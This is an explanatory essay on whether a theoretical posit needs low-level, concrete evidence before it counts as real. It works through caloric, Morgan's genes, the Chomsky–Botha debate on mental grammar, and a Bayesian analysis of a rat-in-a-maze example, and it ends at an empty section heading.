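# Must evidence be low-level and concrete to show that a theoretical posit is real?

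## What is being asked

Scientists often explain what they observe by supposing that something unobserved exists. Chemists supposed that there were atoms, geneticists that there were genes, and linguists that speakers carry rules of grammar in their heads. Some researchers now explain the behaviour of AI systems by supposing that those systems have goals. A *posit* is an unobserved entity, structure or process that a theory requires to exist. To call a posit *real* is to claim that it exists and plays the causal role the theory assigns to it. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when a theory's success gives people reason to believe in its posits. Part of that disagreement is about what kind of evidence is required. Some people accept that a theory fits everything observed so far but still ask for something more "low-level" or "concrete" before they believe in its posits.

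### Caloric and atoms

In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier began his chemistry textbook with the fact that bodies expand when heated. He explained this by two forces, an attraction that holds a body's particles together and a repulsion that drives them apart. The body stays solid while the attraction is stronger. As the repulsion grows, the body melts, and then only the pressure of the atmosphere keeps the liquid from turning to vapour. He attributed the repulsion to *caloric*, a very fine fluid that gets between the particles. But strictly speaking, he wrote, "we are not obliged to suppose this to be a real substance"; it was enough to think of it as the repulsive cause, whatever that might be, and to study its effects mathematically.

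Physicists later gave up caloric. According to a set of LSE study questions on the episode, everyone now agrees that caloric does not exist and that heat comes from the energy of matter, typically of moving particles. Many nineteenth-century chemists took a similar attitude to atoms, using them in calculations but declining to say that they existed, yet scientists kept atoms. What could a careful person at the time have looked for to tell that atoms were real and caloric was not?

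Explanatory success is the obvious candidate, and caloric had a good deal of it. Morris (1972), in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*, found that the fluid had a "central, necessary role" in Lavoisier's account of burning, even though the disclaimer makes it look dispensable. In that account, a gas is a compound of a base and caloric, the matter of heat. When a substance burns, the base of the gas we now call oxygen separates from its caloric and joins the substance, and the released caloric is the heat of the fire. Lavoisier's opponents, who explained burning by another posit, phlogiston, had held that the heat was in the fuel.

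Lavoisier also used caloric, the supposed matter of heat, to explain why many fizzing mixtures warm up, even though the escaping gas should cool them by carrying caloric away. He argued that the reaction must release more caloric than the gas removes. If so, the mixture should warm less the more gas it gives off, and he cited experiments in which it did. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned from the nature of caloric that a sound wave must heat the air it compresses, which it does.

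Philosophers still disagree about how much of this success depended on belief in the fluid. Stathis Psillos argued in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) that the successful laws of the period, including those of calorimetry (the measurement of heat), never depended on the assumption that heat is a material substance. If Psillos is right, a careful reader of the evidence could have kept the laws and suspended belief in the fluid, because the evidence did not bear on it. Chang (2002) replied in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about material caloric were central to the successes. That possibility is more troubling, because it means a posit can contribute to successful explanations and still not exist. The disagreement is partly about what the chemists of the time meant. Cañas (2025) argues in *Metahistorical reasoning and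 philosophical disagreement* that ordinary historical standards can settle it by showing which side has better reconstructed what Lavoisier and the Scottish chemist Joseph Black wrote about whether heat is material.

The contrast between posits that scientists dropped and posits that they kept needs care, because whether a term survived is a poor guide to whether the posit did. Scientists can drop a term while much of the theory survives, and they can keep a term while radically changing what they believe about the thing. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people would now be saying about caloric if physicists had kept the word.

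### Realism, instrumentalism and the as-if reading

*Realism* about a posit is the view that the theory's success is reason to believe in the posit. *Instrumentalism* is the view that the posit is only a device for prediction. An *as-if reading* is the claim that everything observable happens as if the posit existed, which leaves open whether it does.

In philosophy, "scientific realism" usually names a more general position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* breaks into three commitments: the world that scientists investigate does not depend on anyone's mind, claims about unobserved things are literally true or false, and the best theories give people knowledge of those things. Traditional instrumentalists rejected the second, holding that talk of unobservable things has no literal meaning. *What Is Scientific Realism?* contrasts the instrumentalist, for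 whom a theoretical entity is a "useful fiction", with a sceptic who grants that the entity may well exist but holds that the evidence may never be enough to show it. Both can say that things happen as if there were caloric, but only the sceptic thinks there is a further fact about whether caloric exists, even if the evidence cannot show it.

Lavoisier's disclaimer does not quite fit either description. He never doubted that something pushes the particles apart, and left open only what it was. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a recent series of blog posts on psychology, takes him as an example and draws the stronger conclusion that a scientific model need not describe a real entity, so long as the entities in it would produce the phenomenon and are specific enough to investigate. The series also criticizes explanations that propose no entities, and compares a diagnosis of "depression"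 to a mechanic's report that a car has "broken-downness". Its as-if reading lets scientists posit entities freely and correct them later, whereas older instrumentalists wanted to do without posits. It understates Lavoisier's commitment to the fluid, given how much of his chemistry depended on it.

A person can be a realist about some scientific posits and an instrumentalist about others. Most people now are realists about atoms and instrumentalists about caloric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Achinstein goes further and holds that only empirical evidence about a given entity can make a compelling case for it, and that a general argument about the success of science cannot.

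### Shorthand and claims of existence

Some theoretical terms can be used without assuming that anything unobserved exists, so it makes no sense to demand special evidence for them. Psychologists argued about theoretical terms in the 1940s. Some used "hypothetical" as an insult, while others argued that if physicists could posit neutrons, psychologists could posit a dammed-up libido. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that both sides were failing to distinguish two kinds of concept.

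An *intervening variable* is shorthand for a relation among things that people have measured. One of their examples is "habit strength", from Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull's experimenters varied one condition of training at a time, held the others constant, and fitted a curve to each result. Hull then multiplied the curves together:

habit strength = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

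Here N is the number of times the experimenter has rewarded the animal, w the amount of the reward, t the delay before it comes, and t′ the time separating the stimulus from the response; M, k, j, u and i are constants. A critic who asks whether habit strength really exists can only be asking whether the animal's response varies with these four measured quantities as the equation specifies. If it does, habit strength "exists" in that trivial sense, and nobody could reject the concept while accepting the data. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that one could bracket the same terms into 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, and that convenience is the only ground for choosing among them.

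A *hypothetical construct*, by contrast, involves a claim that something unobserved exists or happens. The molecules of a gas are an example. One can derive the law PV = K (at a fixed temperature, pressure times volume stays constant) by assuming that a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics, bounce without losing energy, do not attract one another and are tiny compared with the distances between them. But one cannot deduce from the law alone that there are particles, or that they strike the walls of the container. The truth of the law is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the truth of the molecular theory, since the law could hold in a world without molecules. The whole difficulty about evidence comes from the theory's content beyond the law, which MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning", a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

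The same word can belong to either kind, depending on how people use it. If "habit strength" comes to mean a state of the nervous system, it carries surplus meaning, and the theory can be false even though every curve fits. The meaning of "libido" changed in this way without anyone announcing it. Psychoanalytic writers introduced it as a general name for a set of sexual needs, then described it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety, which requires something with causal properties. Lavoisier also used "caloric" in both ways. Defining it as "the repulsive cause, whatever that may be" commits him to very little, but his explanation of burning needs a fluid that a gas stores and a fire releases, which is a hypothetical construct.

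Hull had asked that a concept be "securely anchored to observables on both sides", meaning to the conditions that the experimenter sets and to the response. MacCorquodale and Meehl took him to mean this as a necessary condition and thought it too strong, because it would turn every concept back into shorthand and exclude much of modern physics, along with some of Hull's own best hypotheses. Their rule was that the existence of a hypothetical construct should be compatible with general knowledge, and in particular with what people know at the next lower level of explanation. Libido fits this rule poorly, because the nervous system contains no pipes with fluid in them and no known property of nervous tissue behaves like a fluid under pressure. They added that such a judgement is a best guess while the lower science is incomplete, since some undiscovered feature of the nervous system might have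 the right formal properties. Under their rule, a posit is acceptable if nothing known at the lower level rules it out, whereas those who want "low-level" evidence require positive evidence from that level.

### Four things the demand can mean

Someone who asks for "low-level, concrete" evidence may want evidence close to direct observation, but how close is disputed. Philosophers generally call something observable if a person can perceive it with unaided senses, which includes planets but not proteins. Scientists usually extend the word to whatever their instruments detect, so a microscope image would meet the demand in their sense but not in the philosophers' sense.

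The request may instead be for *low-level evidence* in the strict sense, which is evidence about the physical parts of a system, such as molecules, neurons or the activations inside an artificial neural network. *Behavioural evidence*, by contrast, concerns what the whole system does, such as its answers, errors and reaction times. The distinction does not depend on how easy something is to observe. A spoken answer is easy to observe but is behavioural evidence, while an electrical recording from one neuron is low-level evidence and requires instruments.

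A person may also want evidence that gives the posit a definite value, such as a number or a place, rather than a general account of what it would explain. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, met this demand even though it does not exist. Lavoisier described an apparatus for measuring caloric and reported how much of it burning phosphorus, charcoal and hydrogen gave off. He was measuring a real quantity, but it was not an amount of fluid.

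Some people want evidence of what happens when researchers change the posit or use it to change something else. The corresponding position in philosophy is entity realism, which holds that being able to manipulate an unobserved thing and use it to intervene elsewhere is good reason to believe in it. *Concrete evidence* here means evidence that ties a posit to a measured value, a place or a causal effect.

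The gene in 1917 shows that a posit can meet some of these demands and not others. Critics complained that the hypothesis of genes "does not deal with known chemical substances" and was "merely a kind of symbolism". The geneticist Morgan (1917) answered them in *The Theory of the Gene*, first on purely predictive grounds. When Gregor Mendel crossed yellow peas with green ones, the second generation had three yellow peas to every green one. A cross of yellow round peas with green wrinkled ones gave four types in the ratio 9:3:3:1, including yellow wrinkled and green round, so whatever stands for colour must separate independently of whatever stands for shape. Morgan held that the power to predict such ratios would justify the hypothesis by itself, even if nobody knew anything more about genes. An instrumentalist could accept this argument, because it doesn't require genes to be real.

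But Morgan also believed that genes had "a real existence", and his other evidence for this met only some of the four demands. Nobody had observed a gene. Morgan could partly meet the demand about physical parts. The fruit fly *Drosophila* has four pairs of chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, and its genes fall into four large groups that tend to be inherited together. Certain characters follow the sex chromosomes from parent to offspring, and when a few flies broke this pattern, microscopists found that the sex chromosomes had been passed on abnormally in just those cases. This is low-level evidence about cells, but the critics wanted chemical evidence, a level further down, and Morgan had none.

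Morgan could meet the demand for a definite place much better, since breeding experiments assigned the variants of a gene to the same position on the same chromosome. His colleagues could even learn how genes were physically arranged before anyone saw the arrangement. The Nobel Prize organisation's article *Thomas H. Morgan* reports that Alfred Sturtevant used breeding results alone to give critical evidence for inversions (stretches of chromosome turned end to end), which microscopists observed only later.

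Morgan reported that he and his colleagues could combine several known genes in one fly and produce white eyes indistinguishable from those of the ordinary white-eyed race. A critic could still object that a breeder acts on flies, and acts on genes only if genes exist. Whether an experiment counts as manipulating the posit may therefore depend on whether one already believes the posit is real.

So in 1917, a critic who wanted to see a gene, or to know what it was made of, had reason to withhold belief, while one who wanted to know its location had much less. No one can judge whether a demand is reasonable without knowing which of the four it is for. There are two opposed views on whether belief requires any of them. On one view, a theory's success in accounting for observations supports at most the as-if reading, and belief in the posit has to wait for a special kind of evidence. On the other,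 which the linguist Noam Chomsky has defended for rules of grammar, evidence that a theory is true is already evidence that its posits exist, and no kind of evidence has special standing.

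## Whether evidence divides into two kinds

Chomsky made his case in a 1976 paper, "On the biological basis of language capacities". The linguist Rudolf Botha replied in *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories: A Chomskyan Paradox* (1979), where he quotes Chomsky's main passages at length and argues that they leave claims about grammar in the mind without empirical content. Both men worked from the same small puzzle about English.

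### A hidden clause

English speakers accept the sentence "Violins are easy to play sonatas on" and the question "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" But they reject the corresponding question about the sonatas, "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?" They can still work out what it means, so the problem seems to be grammatical.

English forms many questions by *wh-movement*, a rule that moves a phrase such as "who" or "what sonatas" to the left of a clause. A clause that already contains such a phrase is an "island", and the rule normally cannot move a second one out of it. This restriction is easiest to notice when every word is audible. "You wonder who plays these sonatas" is a good sentence, but few people would accept "What sonatas do you wonder who plays?"

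Nobody can hear a "who" or a "which" in the violins sentence. Chomsky supposed that it contains a silent one, inside a clause that linguists write like this:

[which for PRO to play sonatas on t]

PRO stands for an unpronounced subject, the unnamed person who plays. The t is a "trace", which marks where "which" was before it moved. The clause means roughly "which one can play sonatas on". Wh-movement cannot take "sonatas" to the front because it is inside an island, so the question about sonatas is ungrammatical. The question about violins is grammatical because "violins" is outside the island.

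Chomsky wrote that in accepting the explanation "we impute existence" to the hidden clause, as a representation in the mind, and to the mental computation that applies the movement rule. In his view, to do so is only to "propose (tentatively, hesitantly, etc.) that our theory is true". A linguist could instead treat the hidden clause and the movement rule as just a device for sorting good sentences from bad ones.

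Smith (1999), in *Psychological reality*, opens with a later remark in which Chomsky equates psychological reality with "truth of a certain theory", and asks why anyone should find this a problem. He answers that people balk at the complexity of what linguists posit. They readily accept that English speakers have a rule putting verbs before objects, because they can hear what is wrong with "John onions eats", but they are less ready to accept three silent elements in "John was too clever to catch". A better reason to hesitate is that people believe in silent elements only because an explanation requires them, and some other explanation might not.

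### Light from the Sun

Chomsky compared the linguist to an astronomer who thinks thermonuclear reactions inside the Sun produce its heat, but who can study only the light from its outermost layer. A critic grants that the theory fits the light and asks how the astronomer knows the reactions are physically real. The astronomer can repeat the evidence and the explanation, or look for more direct evidence, such as the neutrinos the reactions would release. Detecting neutrinos would justify more confidence, but no empirical evidence is conclusive. In Chomsky's view, the neutrinos would support the same conclusion as the light. Linguists are in the same position, but their evidence is what speakers say about sentences.

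In a longer study, *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (1979), Botha checked this comparison against the article by the scientists John Bahcall and Raymond Davis on which Chomsky had modelled it. Bahcall and Davis wanted to know why their observations disagreed with an established theory, and they regarded the neutrino experiment as crucial. They were not answering someone who doubted that the reactions existed, and Botha observed that repeating the old evidence would not have helped them. He was right about the history, but the comparison still holds, because Chomsky himself called the neutrino evidence more direct and more conclusive. He denied only that it was evidence for a different sort of conclusion.

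Botha had a stronger point about how each posit connects to other research. Astronomers use the theory of solar reactions to work out the ages of stars and the abundance of the elements. Chomsky had not shown that his hidden clause helped to explain anything outside grammar, such as speech perception or the loss of language after illness. This is a good reason to be less confident of the clause than of the reactions, but the difference is in how much support each has rather than in the kind of evidence.

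Chomsky then imagined some low-level evidence. In his example, someone finds a pattern of electrical activity in the brain that accompanies every clear case of a wh-clause, whether in a relative clause or in a question. The same pattern then appears when a person speaks or understands "Violins are easy to play sonatas on". Chomsky agreed that this would be a new kind of evidence, which might be more or less persuasive than speakers' judgements, depending on how reliable the recordings were and how well people understood the principles behind them. He rejected the idea that the recording would bear on psychological reality while the judgements had borne only on a hypothesis. He wrote that data do not come marked "for confirming theories" or "for establishing reality".

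The experiment would be convincing because the experimenter first learns what the pattern goes with in sentences where everyone agrees about the clause, and only then looks at the disputed sentence. A grammar with no hidden clause gives no reason to expect the pattern there, so finding it would favour Chomsky's grammar over that rival. A judgement about some new sentence could favour Chomsky's grammar for the same reason. The recording could also mislead, for example if the pattern accompanies any sentence that takes extra effort to understand.

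### Botha's four theses

Linguists call speakers' judgements about sentences internal evidence. External evidence is everything else, including reaction times, slips of the tongue and brain recordings. Chomsky never listed his views about external evidence, so Botha reconstructed them as four theses:

- Evidence about the grammar in people's minds can come from many and varied sources.
- Linguists do not need external evidence, because judgements can be enough.
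- External evidence has no privileged status.
- External evidence cannot conclusively show that a claim about the mind is true.

Botha mostly accepted the remark about conclusiveness, but objected that it holds for every kind of evidence, so we learn nothing from it about external evidence in particular. He added that evidence against a theory carries more weight than evidence that agrees with it, and that Chomsky had almost ignored refutation.

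Botha did not think Chomsky could justify using so many sources of evidence. Chomsky's grammar describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and has no lapses of memory or attention. Botha inferred that data about memory, errors and speech perception are irrelevant in principle to such a grammar, which leaves judgements as the only source. Jerrold Katz, who had written with Chomsky on the same subject, accepted this consequence and held that linguists should ignore errors and reaction times when constructing grammars.

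But observations can still be useful when they involve a factor that a theory leaves out. Physicists who leave air resistance out of their laws can learn about gravity from falling objects if they can estimate the resistance. Speakers' judgements need similar correction, because memory and habits of perception also affect them. Chomsky acknowledged that linguists who question speakers do not know beforehand how much of an answer to attribute to grammar. Internal evidence therefore depends more on factors other than grammar than Botha's contrast allows.

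### What the existence claims add

Botha's main argument was against the thesis that judgements can be enough. Plain grammar A is the explanation of the violins question, with its movement rule, its islands and its silent "which", but without any claim about minds. Chomsky's version, B, contains everything in A and adds the claims that the hidden clause exists as part of a mental representation and that wh-movement exists as part of a mental computation.

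Botha argued that if the added claims are empirical, there must in principle be evidence that bears on them but not on A. Judgements cannot be that evidence, because they bear equally on A and B. A linguist who relies on judgements alone therefore has no evidence that bears on the added claims, and A and B differ only in wording or metaphysics. Botha distinguished this from the point that evidence never proves a theory, since an unproven claim can still be empirical as long as some evidence could bear on it. He concluded that linguists cannot validate claims about mental grammar without external evidence.

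The conclusion does not follow, because the added claims pass Botha's test for empirical content, which is that suitable evidence should be possible. Chomsky had described such evidence, an imagined brain recording that would bear on a grammar in the mind but not on a grammar that makes no claim about minds. He denied only that a linguist must have such evidence before believing the added claims, and a claim can be testable before anyone has tested it.

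That still leaves open whether judgements support the addition. Botha was right that support for a theory does not automatically extend to whatever one adds to it. If a linguist adds to A the claim that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, every judgement that fits A will also fit the enlarged theory, but none of them will be evidence about the weather. The claims about the mind are different, because a judgement is something a speaker does, and something in the speaker has to cause it. A is a theory about sentences. It implies that the question about sonatas is ungrammatical, but not that anybody will reject the question on hearing it. To predict that rejection, a linguist needs an assumption about speakers, which B supplies.

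When A does not itself explain why people judge as they do, it does not compete with B. The judgements can then support the added claims without any separate evidence, because those claims help to explain the judgements. Similarly, the pressure readings that supported the gas law also gave some support to the existence of molecules, which would explain the law. Nobody first had to find readings that were irrelevant to the law.

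How strongly the judgements support the added claims depends on how much more probable the judgements would be if those claims were true than if they were false, which a likelihood ratio expresses. If a different account of speakers predicts the same judgements, those judgements can't decide between the two accounts, and a linguist who wants to choose needs other evidence. That evidence may come from a laboratory, or it may be a judgement about another sentence for which the two accounts predict different judgements.

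### Grammar as a theory of sentences

The philosopher Michael Devitt proposed a different account of this kind in "Linguistics is Not Psychology", a chapter of *Epistemology of Language*, edited by Barber (2003). He calls Chomsky's reasoning a "very fast argument". According to this argument, a grammar is a scientific theory, scientific theories describe real things, and the real things a grammar describes are in the mind, so evidence for the grammar is evidence for rules in the mind. Devitt is a realist about science and accepts the first two claims, but he rejects the third. He thinks a grammar describes the sentences people speak and write, and can be true of them whatever is going on in speakers' heads, just as a theory of horseshoes is different from a theory of the blacksmith's skill.

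Devitt's best example is the honeybee. A bee that returns from a distant source of food performs a "waggle dance" on the vertical face of the honeycomb. The angle between its waggling run and the vertical equals the angle at the hive between the direction of the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. Scientists had long known this rule when Devitt wrote, but they did not know how the bee turned its memory of the food's location into the right dance.

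Whatever the bee does must *respect* the rule, meaning that it must produce dances that fit the rule. But the bee need not *include* the rule among the steps it goes through, and may be unable to represent the angles at all. Devitt thinks the same holds for people. Speakers behave as if they had the rules of their language in their minds, but concluding that they do requires a further psychological assumption. Some linguists agree with him about the limits of their theories. He quotes Gerald Gazdar and colleagues, who in 1985 expressly declined to claim that their grammar was a psychological theory.

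Devitt thereby adds to the plain grammar something missing from Botha's argument, the hypothesis that speakers' minds respect the rules without including them. We cannot decide between this hypothesis and Chomsky's from judgements alone. But Devitt only outlines his alternative. He writes that there is "something-we-know-not-what" within the speaker that respects the rules, and since he defines it by its results, it would fit any other pattern of judgements equally well.

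Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, replies that Devitt attributes to Chomsky a theory of representation that Chomsky has explicitly rejected. On that theory, speakers know rules written in their minds, much as a reader knows the sentences in a book. Chomsky meant a computational model of how the mind works. Slezak also sees the study of spoken and written output as a partial return to the behaviourist period, when linguists took little interest in the systems underlying behaviour.

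Neither reply fully addresses the argument. Devitt allows for a second interpretation of Chomsky, on which the mind embodies rules without representing them, as a mechanical calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic. But a mind can respect a rule without even embodying it. Devitt denies that a grammar's being true is enough for it to describe the machinery in the speaker's head, though he does not deny that this machinery exists and is complicated.

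The violins sentence itself is a bigger problem for Devitt. An observer can measure both of the angles in the bee's rule without knowing anything about the inside of a bee. But nothing in the sound of "Violins are easy to play sonatas on" corresponds to the silent "which" in its hidden clause, so something else must make it true that the sentence contains one. Devitt holds that the linguistic properties of sentences are relations to other things, and he expects that speakers' minds largely determine them. If so, a theory of the hidden clause is partly a theory of whatever in speakers gives the sentence that structure. A grammar with silent elements is therefore more informative about speakers than the rule of the dance is about bees, though this does not establish that the mind carries out wh-movement step by step, since many different processes could have the same result.

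### What would count as the rule

Botha also charged that nobody knows what in the world would make the existence claims true. Physicists can recognize protons and neutrinos by their properties, and Botha allowed that scientists can identify a thing through its effects without seeing it. Physicists can also quantify the Sun's reactions and reproduce them in fusion reactors. It is much less clear what a linguist would have to find in a mind to have found PRO, a trace or an island. Chomsky spoke of mental representations and computations without specifying what they were, and Botha called such terms "at best metaphors, at worst completely contentless". He argued that if nobody can identify a thing, nobody can discover that it lacks the properties the theory assigns to it, so the claim that it exists cannot be refuted and is not empirical.

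Botha anticipated the objection that linguists refute theories of this sort all the time. He answered that they refute only the plain grammar and leave the existence claims untouched. That answer depends on his earlier argument that judgements don't bear on the existence claims. If judgements do bear on them, the existence claims can be refuted too, because speakers who freely accept questions that break the island restriction are evidence against both the grammar and the claim that their minds contain the restriction.

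His question about their meaning remains, because "the mind contains this rule" can mean that the rule plays any of several quite different roles. The problem is not that nobody knows what a mental rule is made of. In 1917 nobody knew what genes were made of either, but Morgan gave them a role definite enough for breeding experiments to locate them.

In *Rules and Representations* (1988), a talk broadly sympathetic to Chomsky, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn separated some of the claims one can make about how rules of grammar correspond to something in the speaker. The weakest is that the whole set of rules accounts for what speakers do, with nothing in the speaker corresponding to any particular rule. A somewhat stronger claim is that groups of rules correspond to something, so that the rules for building words, for example, supply the material for the rules of sound. One can also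 claim that each rule corresponds to a separate internal thing, in which case a speaker with 30 rules would differ physically from a speaker with 40, even if both spoke exactly alike.

The strongest claim is that a rule is "explicitly encoded". This means that the symbols in the rule, and the way they are put together, each correspond to something physical. Pylyshyn gave a mathematical condition for it. Let F be a function that assigns a physical property to each basic symbol. For an expression composed of two parts, P and Q, the condition is

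F(P & Q) = R(F(P), F(Q))

where R is a physical relation that plays the part of "&". Longer expressions require the same step more than once. To deal with (A & B) & C, one first treats A & B as P and C as Q, and then breaks up A & B in turn. A computer that reads a rule from its memory and carries it out satisfies the condition. A planet does not, because it moves as the laws of mechanics require without containing any statement of them.

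Pylyshyn agreed with Chomsky that a claim can be perfectly definite before anyone knows how to test it. But he complained that Chomsky had not made the claim that speakers have internalized a rule definite, because Chomsky treated it as no more than the claim that the best theory includes the rule. This is the part of Botha's charge that still holds. The claim that wh-movement is real can mean several things, and anyone who makes it has to choose one. The weakest version hardly goes beyond the as-if reading, and Devitt could accept it. The strongest version gets little support from people's judgements about violins and sonatas, because minds with very different internal codes could produce the same judgements.

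### Two conditions on being real

Botha suggested two ways to make the claim more definite. His Performance Condition is that a posited mental entity is psychologically real only if people use it in speaking and understanding. His Physical Basis Condition is that it is real only if the mechanisms of the brain somehow realize it. He drew both from Chomsky, who had written that the rules of grammar enter into the processing of speech and that linguists ultimately hope for evidence about the physical mechanisms. Botha thought this put Chomsky in a dilemma, because accepting either condition would privilege evidence about processing or about the brain, while rejecting both would leave the claim obscure.

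But these are conditions on what must be true, and they leave open what anyone must observe. Astronomers would not call the Sun's reactions real unless the reactions took place inside the Sun, but astronomers can learn about them from light that leaves its surface. Similarly, people ordinarily have to understand a sentence to judge it, so their judgements are already evidence about what happens when they understand one. Chomsky could accept both conditions and still deny that any kind of evidence has special standing.

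It is less clear whether the conditions make the claim definite enough. Botha conceded that someone would have to explain what it is for a rule to "enter into" processing. Psychologists once tried a precise answer, the derivational theory of complexity, which held that a sentence is harder to process the more grammatical operations its derivation involves. Pylyshyn mentions its "decisive failure" as one of several early mistakes. The Performance Condition had given researchers something to test, and the result went against them. Many of them concluded that people must use the rules in some other way. That response is reasonable if they specify the other way, but if they don't, the claim is again as vague as Botha said it was.

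The Physical Basis Condition has the opposite difficulty. As Botha worded it, it excludes almost nothing that people actually use, because anyone who thinks that minds depend on brains will agree that the brain "somehow" realizes every mental process. A stricter version could require explicit encoding, but that might exclude too much. Pylyshyn points out that the visual system interprets images as if it assumed that light usually comes from above. Nobody believes that it uses a stored statement of this assumption. The assumption is implicit in how the system is built, and it would be odd to conclude that the system therefore lacks it.

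### Clicks and brain recordings

Chomsky later discussed some real experiments that resemble the one he had imagined, in a 1992 text that *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* reproduces with a lecturer's notes. In a click experiment, people listen to a sentence containing a click and report where the click came. They tend to hear it as closer to a boundary between phrases than it really was. This looks like behavioural evidence that listeners divide sentences into the phrases that linguists posit, but Chomsky thought that it was, for the time being, "more of a discovery about the validity of the experiment than about phrase boundaries". Linguists already had much better evidence for the boundaries, and it belonged to a much richer theory. He considered it highly misleading to call that evidence "linguistic" and the clicks "psychological", as some people did.

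He took a similar view of recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers had found distinctive responses to well-formed expressions and to four types of deviant ones, including expressions that violate limits on how far a phrase can move. These recordings closely resemble the evidence he had described in 1976. He thought they might well be relevant to the study of language, but that, considered apart from the theory of grammar, they were "just curiosities, lacking a theoretical matrix".

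The lecturer notes that such remarks often meet with resistance. They are consistent with the earlier argument, though they can sound like a refusal to take experiments seriously. When a well-supported theory agrees with an untried method, the agreement is mainly a reason to trust the method. Chomsky also allowed that if clicks proved reliable enough, linguists might rely on them where other evidence was indecisive.

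Chomsky did not address one danger here. If agreement with the grammar shows only that the experiment works, researchers may say that disagreement shows only that it doesn't, and then no experiment could count against the grammar. Botha's complaint that Chomsky neglected refutation is strongest here. Researchers can avoid the danger by using the same design as Chomsky's imagined brain recording. They can first establish how reliably clicks indicate phrase boundaries that nobody disputes, then apply the method to a disputed boundary and accept the result, whichever theory it favours.

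## What probability theory says about evidence for a posit

Chomsky thought that a brain recording and a speaker's judgement could support the same conclusion, with one perhaps more persuasive than the other. Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising one's confidence in a hypothesis after an observation, lets us calculate how much more persuasive. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

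The last fraction compares how probable the two hypotheses were before the evidence (their *prior* probabilities), and the fraction on the left compares them afterwards. The middle fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds on H₁ against H₂ by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence.

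### A rat in a maze

Suppose a rat has learned to run through a maze to food. One hypothesis, M1, is that the rat has an internal map of the maze. A rival, M2, is that it has memorized a sequence of turns. Let M1 and M2 each have a prior probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.6 for "neither". Researchers put the rat at its usual starting point and it runs straight to the food. The probability of this is 0.9 if the rat has a map, 0.9 if it has memorized the turns, and 0.1 if neither is true.

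Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.06, and dividing each of these by their total, 0.42, gives the new probabilities. M1 and M2 each rise from 0.2 to about 0.43, and "neither" falls to about 0.14. The run is good evidence for a map over "neither", because that likelihood ratio is 9. But it is no evidence for a map over memorized turns, and more runs from the same starting point would never distinguish between the two.

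A critic might now ask for low-level evidence, such as recordings from brain cells whose activity should follow the rat's position if it has a map. The researchers could also start the rat from a new place, where a map would still lead it to the food but the memorized turns would not. The table shows how each of three findings would affect the case for a map if it came directly after the original run.

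| Further finding | Probability if M1 | Probability if M2 | Probability if neither | M1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear brain recording that fits a map | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| A noisy brain recording that fits a map | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| The rat finds the food from a new starting point | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |

The clear recording is useful evidence and the noisy one is nearly useless, although both come from the same part of the brain. It would take seven noisy recordings with independent errors to match the clear one. The most informative finding is behavioural. A finding's strength as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between the hypotheses, and whether it comes from neurons or from the whole animal matters only insofar as it affects the likelihoods.

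Low-level evidence can still be the only evidence that would help. The new starting point worked as a test because the two mechanisms lead to different behaviour there. Sometimes researchers cannot find such a test, a difficulty that the psychologist John Anderson raised against theories of mental imagery. It is then reasonable to ask for low-level evidence to distinguish between the possible mechanisms.

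The numbers here are invented, and scientists seldom have real ones. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, complained that one can make almost any scientific inference fit Bayes's theorem by choosing suitable degrees of belief after the fact, and that we learn nothing from the fit. That is a fair objection to using the theorem to explain why scientists believed what they did, but it matters less for the comparison between the findings, whose order would be the same for any prior that left M1 in doubt. The least certain number is the 0.1 for "neither", because nobody has listed the mechanisms that "neither" includes, and one of them might predict the rat's success from the new starting point just as well as a map does.

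### A rival that no observation can rule out

The as-if reading of M1 is that everything observable happens as if the rat had a map. If "everything" includes electrode readings as well as the rat's path, then any observation has the same probability on the as-if reading as on M1, and the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. So no evidence, including low-level evidence, can favour M1 over its as-if reading.

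The as-if reading is true if M1 is true, so strictly the two aren't rivals. It covers both the case where the rat has a map and the case where something else, a "lookalike", produces all the same observations. Suppose that M1's original 0.2 was really the probability of the as-if reading, made up of 0.15 for a map and 0.05 for a lookalike. After the original run and the run from the new starting point, the as-if reading has a probability of 0.87, with 0.65 for the map and 0.22 for the lookalike. The map is still three times as probable as the lookalike, and no evidence can change that ratio, so the probability of a map cannot rise above 0.75.

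Yet the evidence has raised the probability of the map from 0.15 to 0.65, because it counted against memorized turns and against "neither". So there can be evidence for a posit even when no evidence distinguishes it from its as-if reading.

Someone who asks for low-level evidence may mean "as if" more narrowly, so that only the rat's *behaviour* is as if it had a map. A brain recording can count against the explanations other than a map that this reading allows, including memorized turns that produce the same behaviour. But if a critic would then say that the recording is also only as if there were a map, the evidence they asked for could not satisfy them.

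### Constructive empiricism

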